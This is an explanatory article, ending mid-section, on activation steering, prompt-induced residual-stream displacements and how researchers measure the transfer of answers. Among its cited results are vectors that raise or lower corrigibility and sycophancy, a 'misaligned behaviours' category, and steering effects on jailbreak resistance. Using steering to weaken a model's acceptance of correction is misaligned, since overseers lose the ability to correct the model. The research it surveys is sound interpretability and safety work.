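# Activation steering and prompt-induced shifts in the residual stream: how far they transfer a model's answers

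## What are residual-stream states, steering vectors and prompt-induced displacements?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing the numbers the model computes as it runs, without changing its weights or the prompt. In the most common version, a researcher adds a steering vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, to the model's internal state at some layer, and the model then writes more cheerfully, for example, or refuses more often.

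Prompts change internal states too, because the model processes every word of them. A researcher can therefore record the change a prompt causes and insert it into a run without the prompt. The transfer is the share of the prompt's effect on the answers that this reproduces. Its size matters both for steering a model with stored vectors and for explaining what a prompt does inside a model.

### How a transformer turns text into states

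Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which produce text from left to right. The model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each, called its embedding. This vector passes through a stack of layers (28 in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J), and each layer adds its output to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum of the embedding and layer outputs the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token position is a state, written $h$. In GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model, a state is a vector of 1,600 numbers.

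Each layer adds to the stream twice. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the update at layer $\ell$ and position $i$ as

$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_{1:i}^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}\big).$$

The formulas leave out a rescaling step that real models include. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small network that works on one position at a time. Attention carries information between tokens, so it takes all the states up to position $i$ as its input.

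An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. From each state a head computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, each by multiplying the state by a fixed matrix. It then compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and averages the values according to how well they match:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i^\top k_m/\sqrt{d_k})},$$

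where $d_k$ is the length of a key. A last matrix turns $o_i$ back into a vector of the stream's size. Because $j$ never exceeds $i$, an instruction at the start of a prompt can affect every position after it, and nothing later can affect the instruction.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's state by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides the results by the same sum, so the difference between two tokens' logits equals the difference between their log probabilities. The margin is the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No", and it measures how strongly the model favours "Yes".

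The additive design is what makes steering plausible in the first place. A vector that someone adds halfway up the stack becomes one more term in the sum, and Elhage and colleagues point out that information in the stream persists unless a later layer actively deletes it. (They saw hints that some heads and neurons do delete things.)

### The key-value cache

A model generates one token at a time. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the model stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. During generation, the prompt is therefore present as keys and values for each of its tokens at every layer, and the model attends to them when it processes each new token.

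An edit to a residual-stream state spreads in two ways, according to *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025). It carries through the remaining layers at the same position, and it affects later tokens, which attend to that position. Belitsky and colleagues warn that repeated edits can compound in both ways and degrade the generated text.

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, show that the complete set of states at any one layer determines the model's next-token output, because keys and values are fixed functions of those states. They checked this by patching, which means recording an internal value in one run (the donor) and putting it in place of the corresponding value in another (the recipient). The donor prompt asked for the capital of Australia and the recipient prompt asked what language people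 speak in France. When they replaced all the recipient's states at a layer with the donor's, the recipient answered "Canberra" and its output distribution matched the donor's exactly. This held at every layer of two small models, one with 30 layers and the other with 24. In layers with sliding-window attention, which look back only over a recent stretch of text, the state alone does not determine a key, because the key also depends on the token's place in the window. Gemma 3 4B uses this kind of attention in 29 of its 34 layers.

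The architecture therefore guarantees complete transfer when the edit covers every position, but only for the next token. To generate a second token, the model starts again from the first layer, and in the layers below the edit it uses keys and values computed from the recipient's own prompt. Steering usually changes much less, often one position at one layer, or several positions with the same vector. The architecture doesn't guarantee transfer for these smaller edits, so only experiments can show how much occurs.

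### The displacement that a prompt causes

Take one question $x$ and two prompts, A and B. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, for example, gave models the same short story with "What topic is this text about?" and with "What emotion does this text express?". Run the model under each prompt and record the state at the same layer and at matching positions. The prompt-induced displacement is the difference:

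$$d(x) = h_B(x) - h_A(x).$$

"Matching" must be defined carefully because two prompts rarely have the same number of tokens. Cheng and Kriegeskorte use the final token of the input, which is sensible because the state there can draw on all the earlier tokens and the model begins its answer from that position.

Over $N$ questions the average displacement is

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d(x_i),$$

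and each single displacement is this average plus a remainder, $d(x) = \bar d + r(x)$. The average holds whatever the change of prompt does to every question alike. The remainder holds what depends on the question. In the story example, asking about emotion ought to send a joyful story and a sad one to different places, and no single average vector can do that.

Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, computes this kind of displacement for role prompts. The persona's effect is the state from a prompt that assigns a persona, such as Karl Marx, minus the state from the same prompt with "a thoughtful person" in place of the persona.

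A displacement is a measurement, and it becomes a steering vector when someone adds it to a state to change what the model does. Many steering vectors come from other sources, such as the difference between example answers that do and do not show some trait.

### Three ways to edit a state

The simplest edit is addition, $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and the number $\alpha$ is its strength. This shifts every state by the same vector, $\alpha v$.

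Replacement substitutes the donor's state for the recipient's, $h' = h_{\text{donor}}$. *StateSwap* (2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions. The experimenters recorded the state at a special marker token while the model looked for support for the options, then inserted it into a run on the same question in which the model was eliminating options. They also did the reverse. When the marker was anywhere but its usual place at the end of the prompt, more than 95% of the outputs were incoherent or impossible to read as an answer.

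It is also possible to set only the component along one direction and leave the rest of the state alone. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, give the formula

$$h' = h + \frac{(q^* - v^\top h)\,v}{\lVert v\rVert^2},$$

where $v^\top h$ is the state's current projection on the direction $v$ and $q^*$ is the projection the experimenter wants. Choosing $q^* = 0$ erases the component, which researchers call directional ablation.

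A toy case with two numbers per state shows how the edits differ. Suppose the recipient's state is $(1, 4)$, the donor's is $(3, 0)$, and the direction of interest is $(1, 0)$. Adding that direction at strength 2 gives $(3, 4)$, and so does setting the first number to 3. Replacing the whole state with the donor's gives $(3, 0)$ and loses the 4, which stands for everything else a real model's state holds, including the question. For another question with state $(2.5, 1)$, setting still makes the first number 3, but adding makes it 4.5, which may lie outside the natural range, the values that ordinary inputs produce. Che and Li therefore treat addition, ablation and replacement as different interventions, and a result for one does not carry over to the others.

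Adding a question's own displacement at strength 1 is the same as replacing its state with the one under prompt B, since $h_A(x) + d(x) = h_B(x)$. Adding the average displacement instead gives a state that differs from $h_B(x)$ by $r(x)$. Even an exact match is not equivalent to running the model under prompt B, because the surrounding tokens still come from prompt A and the later layers still use them, as Cheng and Kriegeskorte note about their own replacements.

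### The central question, and three claims that are easy to confuse

Xu's experiments tested whether adding the displacement to a run without prompt B makes the model answer as it would under B. Rebuilding the state from stored displacements preserved the answers well while the persona text was still in the prompt, but recovered little of them once the text was removed.

One could draw three different conclusions from results like these. The weakest is that the state moved. This is almost always true, because the prompts contain different tokens, and Cheng and Kriegeskorte found some change even in the early layers. But the state can move for reasons unrelated to the answer, such as prompt B being longer or more polite.

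The claim that the edit changed the answer is stronger, because it shows that the edit can control the answer, but it does not show that the model ordinarily works this way. A large enough edit can activate pathways that normal inputs leave inactive. For example, Che and Li studied a published feature of Gemma 2 2B that separates names familiar to the model from unfamiliar ones. Pushing the feature hard made the model decline to answer, but setting it to values it takes on real inputs barely changed how often the model declined.

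The strongest claim is that the prompt changes the answer through this displacement. Supporting it requires keeping prompt B, cancelling the displacement, and checking whether the answer returns to what it was under prompt A. A null result is hard to interpret, because other parts of the model may carry the same information and keep the behaviour intact. *State Transfer Reveals Reuse in Controlled Routing* (2026) cautions that if the donor's behaviour returns only after training a new slot in the prompt, the experiment shows that the behaviour can be rebuilt, but not that the original location carried it.

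Che and Li call these claims association, control and use. They place sufficiency between control and use. Sufficiency means that values from natural inputs are enough to reproduce the behaviour. The central question is mostly about sufficiency. A full "yes" would mean that the displacement is enough to produce B's answers, but the model might not depend on that displacement when B is present.

### History: the methods of 2023

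The methods in use today go back largely to four papers from the second half of 2023. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, August 2023) introduced activation addition. Some earlier work had run a new gradient-descent optimisation to find each steering vector. Activation addition instead runs the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts one set of states from the other, multiplies the difference by a chosen strength and adds the result to the states in a new run. The unsteered model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the love vector added it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". When a wedding vector was added at the best layer of GPT-2 XL, over 90% of completions contained wedding words, compared with about 2% without it.

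Two papers from October 2023 are closer to the central question because they tested replacing actual prompt text with a vector. When a prompt reads "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model infers the task from the examples and answers "Yellow". In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) took the whole state at the last arrow and patched it into a run with only the real query and an arrow. They took the state from a prompt with a dummy query, so it could not contain the answer to the real one. Across 18 simple tasks, the patch kept around 80–90% of the accuracy that the examples gave. Without it, accuracy was 10–20%. They also tested prompts whose examples turned verbs into the past tense, while patching in a state from a task that turned verbs into "-ing" forms. The model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. This is strong transfer, but the answers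 were only one token long.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, used addition. They looked for the attention heads that did most to restore the right answer in prompts with scrambled examples. They then averaged each head's output over many intact prompts and summed the averages (ten heads, in GPT-J) into a "function vector". Adding it to prompts with no examples raised GPT-J's accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding a plain average of the states instead raised it only to 9.5%. These figures cover only queries that the model got right with ten examples in the prompt, so 57.5% is roughly the share of the examples' effect that the function vector recovered. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy with the function vector reached 83.8%. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) still described the mechanism behind such vectors as poorly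 understood.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition in December 2023, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They replaced the single pair of prompts with hundreds of multiple-choice questions, each in two copies that differed only in the answer letter at the end. They averaged the differences between the states at that letter to get the steering vector, then added it at every position after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector at strength 1 raised the average probability of the "corrigible" answer, the one that accepts correction by humans, from 0.57 to 0.83. For sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, the same procedure was meant to raise the probability of the sycophantic answer but lowered it slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60.

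## How is a steering vector made and applied, and what does it change?

Most researchers still make steering vectors much as Panickssery and colleagues did. They collect texts that show a behaviour and texts that do not, average the model's states over each set, and subtract one average from the other. Computing this difference of means requires no training, only one run of the model on each text.

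### Making the vector

Write $P$ for the set of texts that show the behaviour, $N$ for the set that do not, and $h_j$ for the state the model computes on text $j$ at the chosen layer. The steering vector is

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{j \in P} h_j - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} h_j .$$

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, built vectors of this kind for twelve concepts, including joy, evil and lying. For each concept, a language model wrote 500 texts in the first person, as if the concept were speaking. The negative set was either 500 texts about the opposite concept or 500 texts the model generated from an empty prompt. A text has one state per token at each layer, so they averaged the states over all its tokens to get a single $h_j$. Panickssery and colleagues instead took the state at one token, the answer letter. Ten positive and ten negative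 texts were enough for Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau to make a working vector.

If $P$ and $N$ contain the same questions under two different prompts, $v$ equals the average displacement $\bar d$, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Without that pairing, any other difference between the sets also gets into the vector. For example, if the joyful texts are all in the first person and the others are not, adding $v$ will push the model towards the first person as well as towards joy.

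The wording of the contrasting prompts affects a steering vector's direction more than its average effect on the answers. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), seven types of prompt produced vectors from the same data, with cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet the vectors had similar average effects, and datasets that were hard to steer with one prompt type were hard to steer with all of them. Speaking of "the" sycophancy direction in a model is therefore risky, since several quite different vectors may steer sycophancy about equally well.

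### Choosing the layer and the positions

During a run, the researcher replaces the state at the chosen layer with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

and lets the remaining layers continue from there. The layer is usually somewhere in the middle of the stack. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered early layers, the tokens that became likely had less to do with the concept. Very late layers have the opposite problem, because little computation remains that could make use of the vector.

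*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering at two depths in each of two models, scoring the answers from 0 to 2. The difference of means scored 0.297 at layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B and 0.178 at layer 20. In Gemma 2 9B it scored 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31. The layer nearer the middle scored higher in both models, but two layers per model are weak evidence for a general rule, and in practice people try several.

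Researchers also choose which tokens to steer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues added the same vector at every position of the prompt, and also tested adding it only at the last position. Others steer the tokens of the answer, or only the first few. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found in *Steer Like the LLM* no substantial difference between steering both the question and the answer and steering the answer alone.

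But they did find a difference between steering and prompting. They measured how far a prompt asking for sycophancy moved the states of Llama 3.2 3B at each token of its answer. The prompt moved the states at some tokens a lot and at others hardly at all. A constant vector moves the state by the same amount at every token, so it must move some too much or others too little.

### Choosing the strength

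The effect of a given $\alpha$ depends on the length of $v$, so a strength of 20 in one paper may have less effect than a strength of 2 in another. Wu and colleagues scale most of their vectors to length 1 and then set the strength relative to the largest projections they observed, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues mostly leave theirs unscaled.

What happens as the strength grows is easiest to see in the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse. It has no layers, only one vector per context and an unembedding matrix, and it has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. Let $p(z)$ be the probability of next token $z$ without steering. Let $M(z)$ be the average log probability of $z$ after the positive contexts minus its average after the negative ones. Steering then gives

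$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}} .$$

The formula multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\alpha M(z)}$, then divides by the denominator so that the probabilities sum to 1 again. Suppose the only possible tokens are "the" ($M = 0$), "sad" ($M = 2$) and "despair" ($M = 3$).

| Strength | "the" | "sad" | "despair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
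| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 4 | 0% | 14% | 86% |

The probability of "sad" first rises and then falls, although the token belongs to the target concept. A token's probability rises only while its $M$ is above the current average, and that average increases as probability moves to tokens with high $M$. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every token's probability rises and then falls in this way, except for tokens with the largest or smallest $M$. The probability of the concept as a whole keeps rising along an S-shaped curve.

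Steering also raises cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. For small $\alpha$, the increase averaged over contexts is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(M)\,\alpha^2$. Because the benefit starts out proportional to $\alpha$ and the damage to $\alpha^2$, the damage from a weak push is small relative to the benefit. A push that is too weak barely changes the answers, though, and past some strength the damage outgrows the benefit.

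Real transformers also rescale the state before using it, so when $\alpha v$ is much larger than everything else in the state, only the direction of $v$ is left. If the vector is added at every position, the output no longer depends on the prompt. In experiments on eleven models, from 9 million to 8 billion parameters, Taimeskhanov and colleagues saw the bumps, the quadratic rise in cross-entropy and the levelling-off at high strength. At strength 200, steering towards joy made words like "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" the most likely next tokens.

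The S-shaped curve held up less well. It appeared in most cases and was clearer for joy than for lying. In one case, the language model that judged whether each text showed the concept counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, which produced a false early rise in the curve. A stricter judging prompt removed most of that rise.

Bas and Novak report a different pattern in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025). As they raised the strength from 1 to 20 on Llama 3.1 8B, the target trait typically peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell across the whole range, to nearly zero at the top. The two findings probably differ because the judges used different criteria. The judge that Taimeskhanov and colleagues used accepted any related word, even in nonsense, so a string of joyful words would pass. Bas and Novak's judge rated how well the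 whole response exhibited the trait, and would give that string a low score.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the steering strength in two steps. The first is to find the largest value before the output visibly degenerates, for example by collapsing onto a few tokens. The second is to pick the strength below that value that most expresses the concept while keeping the rise in cross-entropy within a set limit. Bas and Novak report that vectors built from more examples can be applied at higher strengths. Across 50 behaviours, the gap between a behaviour's positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with how well steering worked (−0.045).

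### Does steering do as well as asking?

Bas and Novak compared steering vectors with the obvious alternative, an instruction, on those 50 behaviours, which they sorted into five categories. To make each vector, they wrote five prompts that call for the behaviour and five that call for the opposite or for neutral behaviour, combined each prompt with 20 questions, and took the difference between the two sets' mean activations at layer 15. The prompting baseline was an instruction of the form "You are [persona description]", followed by the question. GPT-4.1 scored the answers for the behaviour from 0 to 100.

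| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes (pirate, vegan advocate) | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures (Marie Curie, Alan Turing) | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The fifth category, style and format, gave mixed results. Steering produced double spacing well but often did worse than the baseline on capital letters.

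Bas and Novak explain the pattern by distinguishing dispositions from knowledge. On their account, a vector can change the tone of a model's answers, for instance by making them more neurotic or sycophantic, but it cannot supply the facts of Marie Curie's life unless the context has already brought them up.

That may be right, but the experiment does not isolate knowledge, and writing in capital letters requires no knowledge. Another possible reason is that the vector is an average over questions. Extraversion looks much the same whatever the user asks, but questions about Marie Curie's childhood and her laboratory call for different facts, and one average vector cannot hold both. This explanation also fits the archetypes poorly, since a pirate's vocabulary hardly changes with the question. In the sweep over strengths, however, archetypes reached higher peak scores than personality traits,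 the reverse of their order in the table.

Steering's small leads are in trait scores, which the judge gave separately from scores for answer quality. Across all trials, relevance to the question averaged 44.0 under steering, against 78.6 and 82.4 for prompting in the two models that Bas and Novak prompted. Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. The steering averages may include strengths that nobody would choose in practice. Bas and Novak also warn that a judge may reward caricature over a subtler and more realistic portrayal. The trait score measures how much of a trait the answers show, and two methods can both score 90 while giving different answers to every question, so the table does not measure transfer.

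Heyman and Vandeputte compared steering and prompting more fairly by adjusting the steering strength until the steered answers were as coherent as the prompted ones, then scoring both for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with the difference of means at one layer scored 30.2 and prompting scored 95.7. Letting coherence drop to 80 out of 100 raised the steering score only to 49.8. Bas and Novak had found steering slightly ahead on similar traits in the same model family, so their steered model's higher trait scores probably came with less coherent answers.

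AxBench builds the quality of the answer into a single score. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tried to make the two Gemma models work each one into answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f},$$

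where $c$, $r$ and $f$ are the ratings. A zero on any of them makes the score zero, so an answer full of bridges that ignores the instruction earns nothing.

On this measure, prompting averaged 0.894 and the difference of means 0.239. A vector trained on example answers, which Wu and colleagues call ReFT-r1, reached 0.543. The difference of means was among the best methods for detecting a concept in text, scoring 0.942 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So a direction that detects a concept well can still be poor at steering the model's answers toward it. A plausible reason is that training takes into account how the vector affects the model's output, while subtracting averages does not.

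Wu and colleagues also found that steering with sparse autoencoders worked poorly, scoring only 0.165. These networks break a state down into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the features' labels were partly at fault. They matched features to the tags people put on Stack Exchange posts, filtered out features unlikely to affect the output, and chose a strength for each one. This brought sparse autoencoders close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that averaged 0.615 on the benchmark, but they still fell short of prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen call prompting a somewhat unfair comparison because developers train these models to follow instructions, but that training is also why the comparison matters in practice.

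Some newer methods do beat it on this benchmark. Heyman and Vandeputte let the strength depend on the state,

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,z, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\; w^\top h + b),$$

where $z$ is the steering vector. They trained $z$, $w$ and $b$ at every layer so that the steered states would match those a prompt produces. This scored 0.871 on Gemma 2 2B, where prompting scored 0.731, and 1.120 on Gemma 2 9B, where prompting scored 1.075. In the persona tests it also came out ahead of prompting in all three models.

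Much of that gain seems to come from steering all the layers. A trained vector of constant strength at every layer did nearly as well on the personas, and beat prompting in two of the three models. Varying the strength by token helped much more when only one layer was steered.

A method that scores higher on the benchmark can still have side effects. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods on the same two models with 15 metrics, including mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. No activation steering method beat prompting at producing the target concept without causing more side effects overall. Some of their results for 50 concepts on Gemma 2 2B show the size of this trade-off. All three measures run from 0 to 2.

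| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer method | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

The difference of means is worse than prompting in every column. The all-layer method produces more of the concept but reduces relevance, which may be acceptable when the concept matters most. Yang and colleagues also found that weak steering sometimes improved a metric unrelated to the target, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement. This is compatible with the increase in cross-entropy, which measures average prediction error over ordinary text and can rise while one benchmark score improves.

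### How the added vector reaches the answer

The vector can affect the output along two routes. Since each layer adds to the residual stream, $\alpha v$ itself carries through to the end. The later layers also compute something different because their input has changed. In the notation of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the final logits are

$$y(\alpha) = W\,\mathrm{LN}\big(h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)\big),$$

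where $W$ is the unembedding matrix, LN is the rescaling step and $R(\alpha)$ collects all the changes in what the later layers add.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, studied how steering vectors affect later layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They had trained the vectors by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems, so some of their findings may not hold for difference-of-means vectors. They steered one layer at a time and subtracted the unsteered state from the steered state at each later layer to get the induced shift. Then they compared each token's shift with the average shift at that layer.

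In the Qwen model, the cosine similarity was at least 0.8 one layer after the injection. It declined in later layers but stayed above 0.3, and it rose again towards the end. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine similarity close to 0. The later layers therefore change the shift differently for different tokens, but it keeps a common direction.

That direction was nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at the later layers, even though steering at many different layers improved accuracy by similar amounts. Sinii and colleagues conclude that vectors at different layers work by different means. To test whether the direction mattered, they trained new vectors at two middle layers, constrained to be perpendicular to the originals, and neither performed as well as the original.

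Vectors at the last two layers illustrate both routes. A vector at the last layer has no later layers to influence, so it only changes the logits directly. In the Qwen model, it mainly raised the probability that the answer would begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt recovered about three quarters of the vector's benefit. The vector one layer earlier did better and worked largely through the last MLP. When Sinii and colleagues injected it after the attention step, it kept over half of its gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama.

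Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tested whether the induced shift is what changes the answer. They gave Gemma 3 4B multiple-choice questions along with a suggestion of a wrong answer. Their directions came from fine-tuning the model in four ways to resist such suggestions, and averaging how far each kind of training moved its states on the same prompts. They added one of these directions to the original model at an attention or MLP output and recorded the shift it caused in the residual stream at later layers. Then they repeated the run, subtracting the recorded shift at one later layer. The share of the effect that this removed is

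$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{steered}} - \Delta_{\text{blocked}}}{\Delta_{\text{steered}}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the average change, relative to the unsteered model, in the margin between the correct and the suggested answer. Over 32 prompts the share was close to 1 for all four directions.

This strongly confirms that the effect travels through the residual stream, but the architecture nearly guarantees it. If the subtraction covers every position that the added direction has reached, the states at that layer return to their unsteered values, and so must everything computed from them, as Qasim and colleagues' result about complete sets of states implies. The test therefore doesn't show which part of the shift matters. Subtracting only the component along the common direction would be more informative.

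In a second experiment, whose result was less predictable, Gautam and colleagues patched a single state at layer 26 from a fine-tuned model into the original model, on the same prompt. They used only prompts where the fine-tuned model answered correctly and the original gave the suggested answer. The patch corrected the original model's answer on 78% of these prompts, while patches at early layers did little. By layer 26 of 34, then, one state held most of what was needed to change the answer, at least on these selected prompts.

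Later layers can also make the effect of a crude steering vector more like that of a prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte measured the distance between steered and prompted states in Llama 3.2 3B, as a fraction of the distance between unsteered and prompted states. When they added a vector at a single layer, the ratio jumped above 1 at that layer, meaning the steered states were further from the prompted states than the unsteered ones were. Some layers later, the ratio had fallen below 1.

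## How is the transfer of an answer measured?

Researchers measure transfer by comparing the answers from three runs on the same question: the recipient without an edit (prompt A), the recipient with the edit, and the donor (prompt B). The distance between steered and prompted states does not measure transfer, because states that lie close together can still lead to different answers. Researchers may count how often the edit changes the answer, measure how far it moves the margin between answers, or compare the full probability distributions. These measures can give very different results for the same edit.

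### Flips and margins in a toy example

An answer flips when the edit changes which answer the model gives. To see how flips relate to margins, take a toy model with two numbers per state, where the margin for "Yes" over "No" is

$$m = u^\top h, \qquad u = (0.5, -1).$$

Suppose changing prompt A to prompt B adds the displacement $d = (1, -1)$ to every state. The margin then rises by $u^\top d = 0.5 + 1 = 1.5$ on every question.

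| State under prompt A | Margin before | Margin after | Probability of "Yes" before | Probability of "Yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.5) | −1.0 | +0.5 | 27% | 62% |
| (0, 4) | −4.0 | −2.5 | 2% | 8% |

The answer to the first question flips to "Yes" and the answer to the second stays "No", although the edit shifted both margins by the same amount. A flip rate therefore depends on how close the questions were to the boundary as well as on the edit. Changes in probability have the same problem to a lesser degree, with "Yes" gaining 35 percentage points on one question and 6 on the other. Measuring the change in margin avoids this problem, but even a large change may not affect anything the user reads.

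Suppose a researcher thinks the direction $(1, 0)$ produces the effect and inserts only the part of $d$ along it. The margin rises by 0.5, one third of the full effect. The rest of the displacement, $(0, -1)$, is equally long but produces the other two thirds. After this partial edit, the two margins are −0.5 and −3.5, so neither answer flips. Someone who counted only flips would wrongly conclude that the part along $(1, 0)$ has no effect.

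Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, ran the same kind of test on real models. These models choose among tools, such as a weather lookup or a calendar, by writing a tool's name. The researchers took two requests that call for different tools and subtracted the state at one request's last token from the state at the other's. Then they added either this whole difference or only its part along a steering vector, which they had built from other requests. At 29 layers across five models, adding the whole difference closed at least a fifth of the logit gap between the two tools. At those layers, adding only the part along the steering vector had 30–84% of that effect. In a real model, unlike the toy one, the effects of the parts need not add up to the effect of the whole, because the later layers are not linear.

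They also found that as they increased the steering strength, the state's similarity to the average state for the target tool rose smoothly, but the tool call switched at a single point.

The measured flip rate also depends on how much of the answer has to match. With 150 tools to choose from, steering at the last layer nearly always produced the first token of the target tool's name, but it produced the full name only 20–25% of the time in the three models tested. An edit made once at the last layer directly affects only the first token, so a model could write "get" for "get_news" and then complete the name of the weather tool that the request called for.

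### One neuron, two wordings

Huang and Liu (2026) give an unusually clear example of similar changes in margin having different outcomes in *When Every Choice Is Correct*. They asked Qwen3-4B for a number from 1 to 30, so every integer in that range was a correct answer. They then changed the activation of one MLP neuron in layer 29, at the last position before the number, from −9.86 to −8.04.

The model writes 17 and 15 one digit at a time, and it wrote "1" first with or without the edit. Huang and Liu removed the edit before the model processed that digit. But the keys and values from the edited position stayed in the cache and affected whether the model wrote 7 or 5 next.

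| Prompt | 7/5 margin before | 7/5 margin after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]." | +0.390 | −0.030 | 17 becomes 15 |
| "Select a single integer from 1 through 30, inclusive." | +10.93 | +10.57 | stays 17 |

The edit on the second prompt was 5% stronger. At that strength, the margin fell by 0.441 on the first prompt and by 0.360 on the second, so the effects were similar in size. However, the fall on the second prompt was only 3.3% of the starting margin. The prompts also differ in wording and in the text the model wrote before its number, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the starting margin.

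Huang and Liu selected the first prompt because its answer switched. They had measured 199 combinations of edit and prompt across eighteen prompts, and only one changed the most probable number. On that prompt, the margin between 17 and 15 started at 0.39, while the median starting margin across the eighteen prompts was about 19.8. The example therefore shows that such an edit can change an answer, but not how often this happens. It also doesn't show transfer in the strict sense, because the experimenters chose the size of the change instead of copying the neuron's value from another prompt.

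The margin on the first prompt moved gradually as the edit grew stronger. At 87.5% of the final strength the model still answered 17, and at full strength it answered 15. A researcher who stopped at 87.5% would have recorded almost the same change in margin but no change in the answer.

A margin also covers only two candidates, so when many answers are possible, the choice of rival can decide whether an edit appears to help or hurt. On the first prompt, the same edit lowered the probability of 17 from 60% to 49%, and 15 gained what 17 lost. But the log odds of 17 over 23 rose by 0.40, because the probability of 23, already very low, fell by a larger proportion.

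### Large shifts without flips

Steering can also shift the margin between two answers across a whole set of questions without changing any of the answers. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) wrote ten scenarios and asked Qwen2.5-7B two questions about each, one citing a rule and one about the consequences. The two questions in each pair had opposite correct answers. Shi then added a direction that separates the two ways of asking. On the ten questions about consequences, the log odds of "acceptable" over "unacceptable" rose by 2.61 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 14. None of those ten judgements changed, while three of the ten judgements on the rule questions did.

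Shi suggests that the direction has more influence on rule-framed judgements, while also noting a ceiling effect, since the model already judged eight of the ten consequence questions correctly and with confidence. I don't need the difference in influence to explain the result

The starting margins alone could account for the difference between zero flips and three. Some of the ten questions may also have started on the "acceptable" side, where a push towards "acceptable" cannot flip the answer. With only ten questions of each kind, zero flips against three is weak evidence of any real difference.

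*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an edit that moved the margin in the intended direction by an average of 70% of its original size. A slightly stronger version flipped the final answer in 28% of cases. These figures are compatible because a 70% shift is too small to flip a typical answer, but readers would get very different impressions from seeing only one or the other.

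### The fraction of the natural contrast

A margin movement of 1.5 may be nearly everything the prompt does or only a small part of it. Dividing by the natural contrast puts it on a scale:

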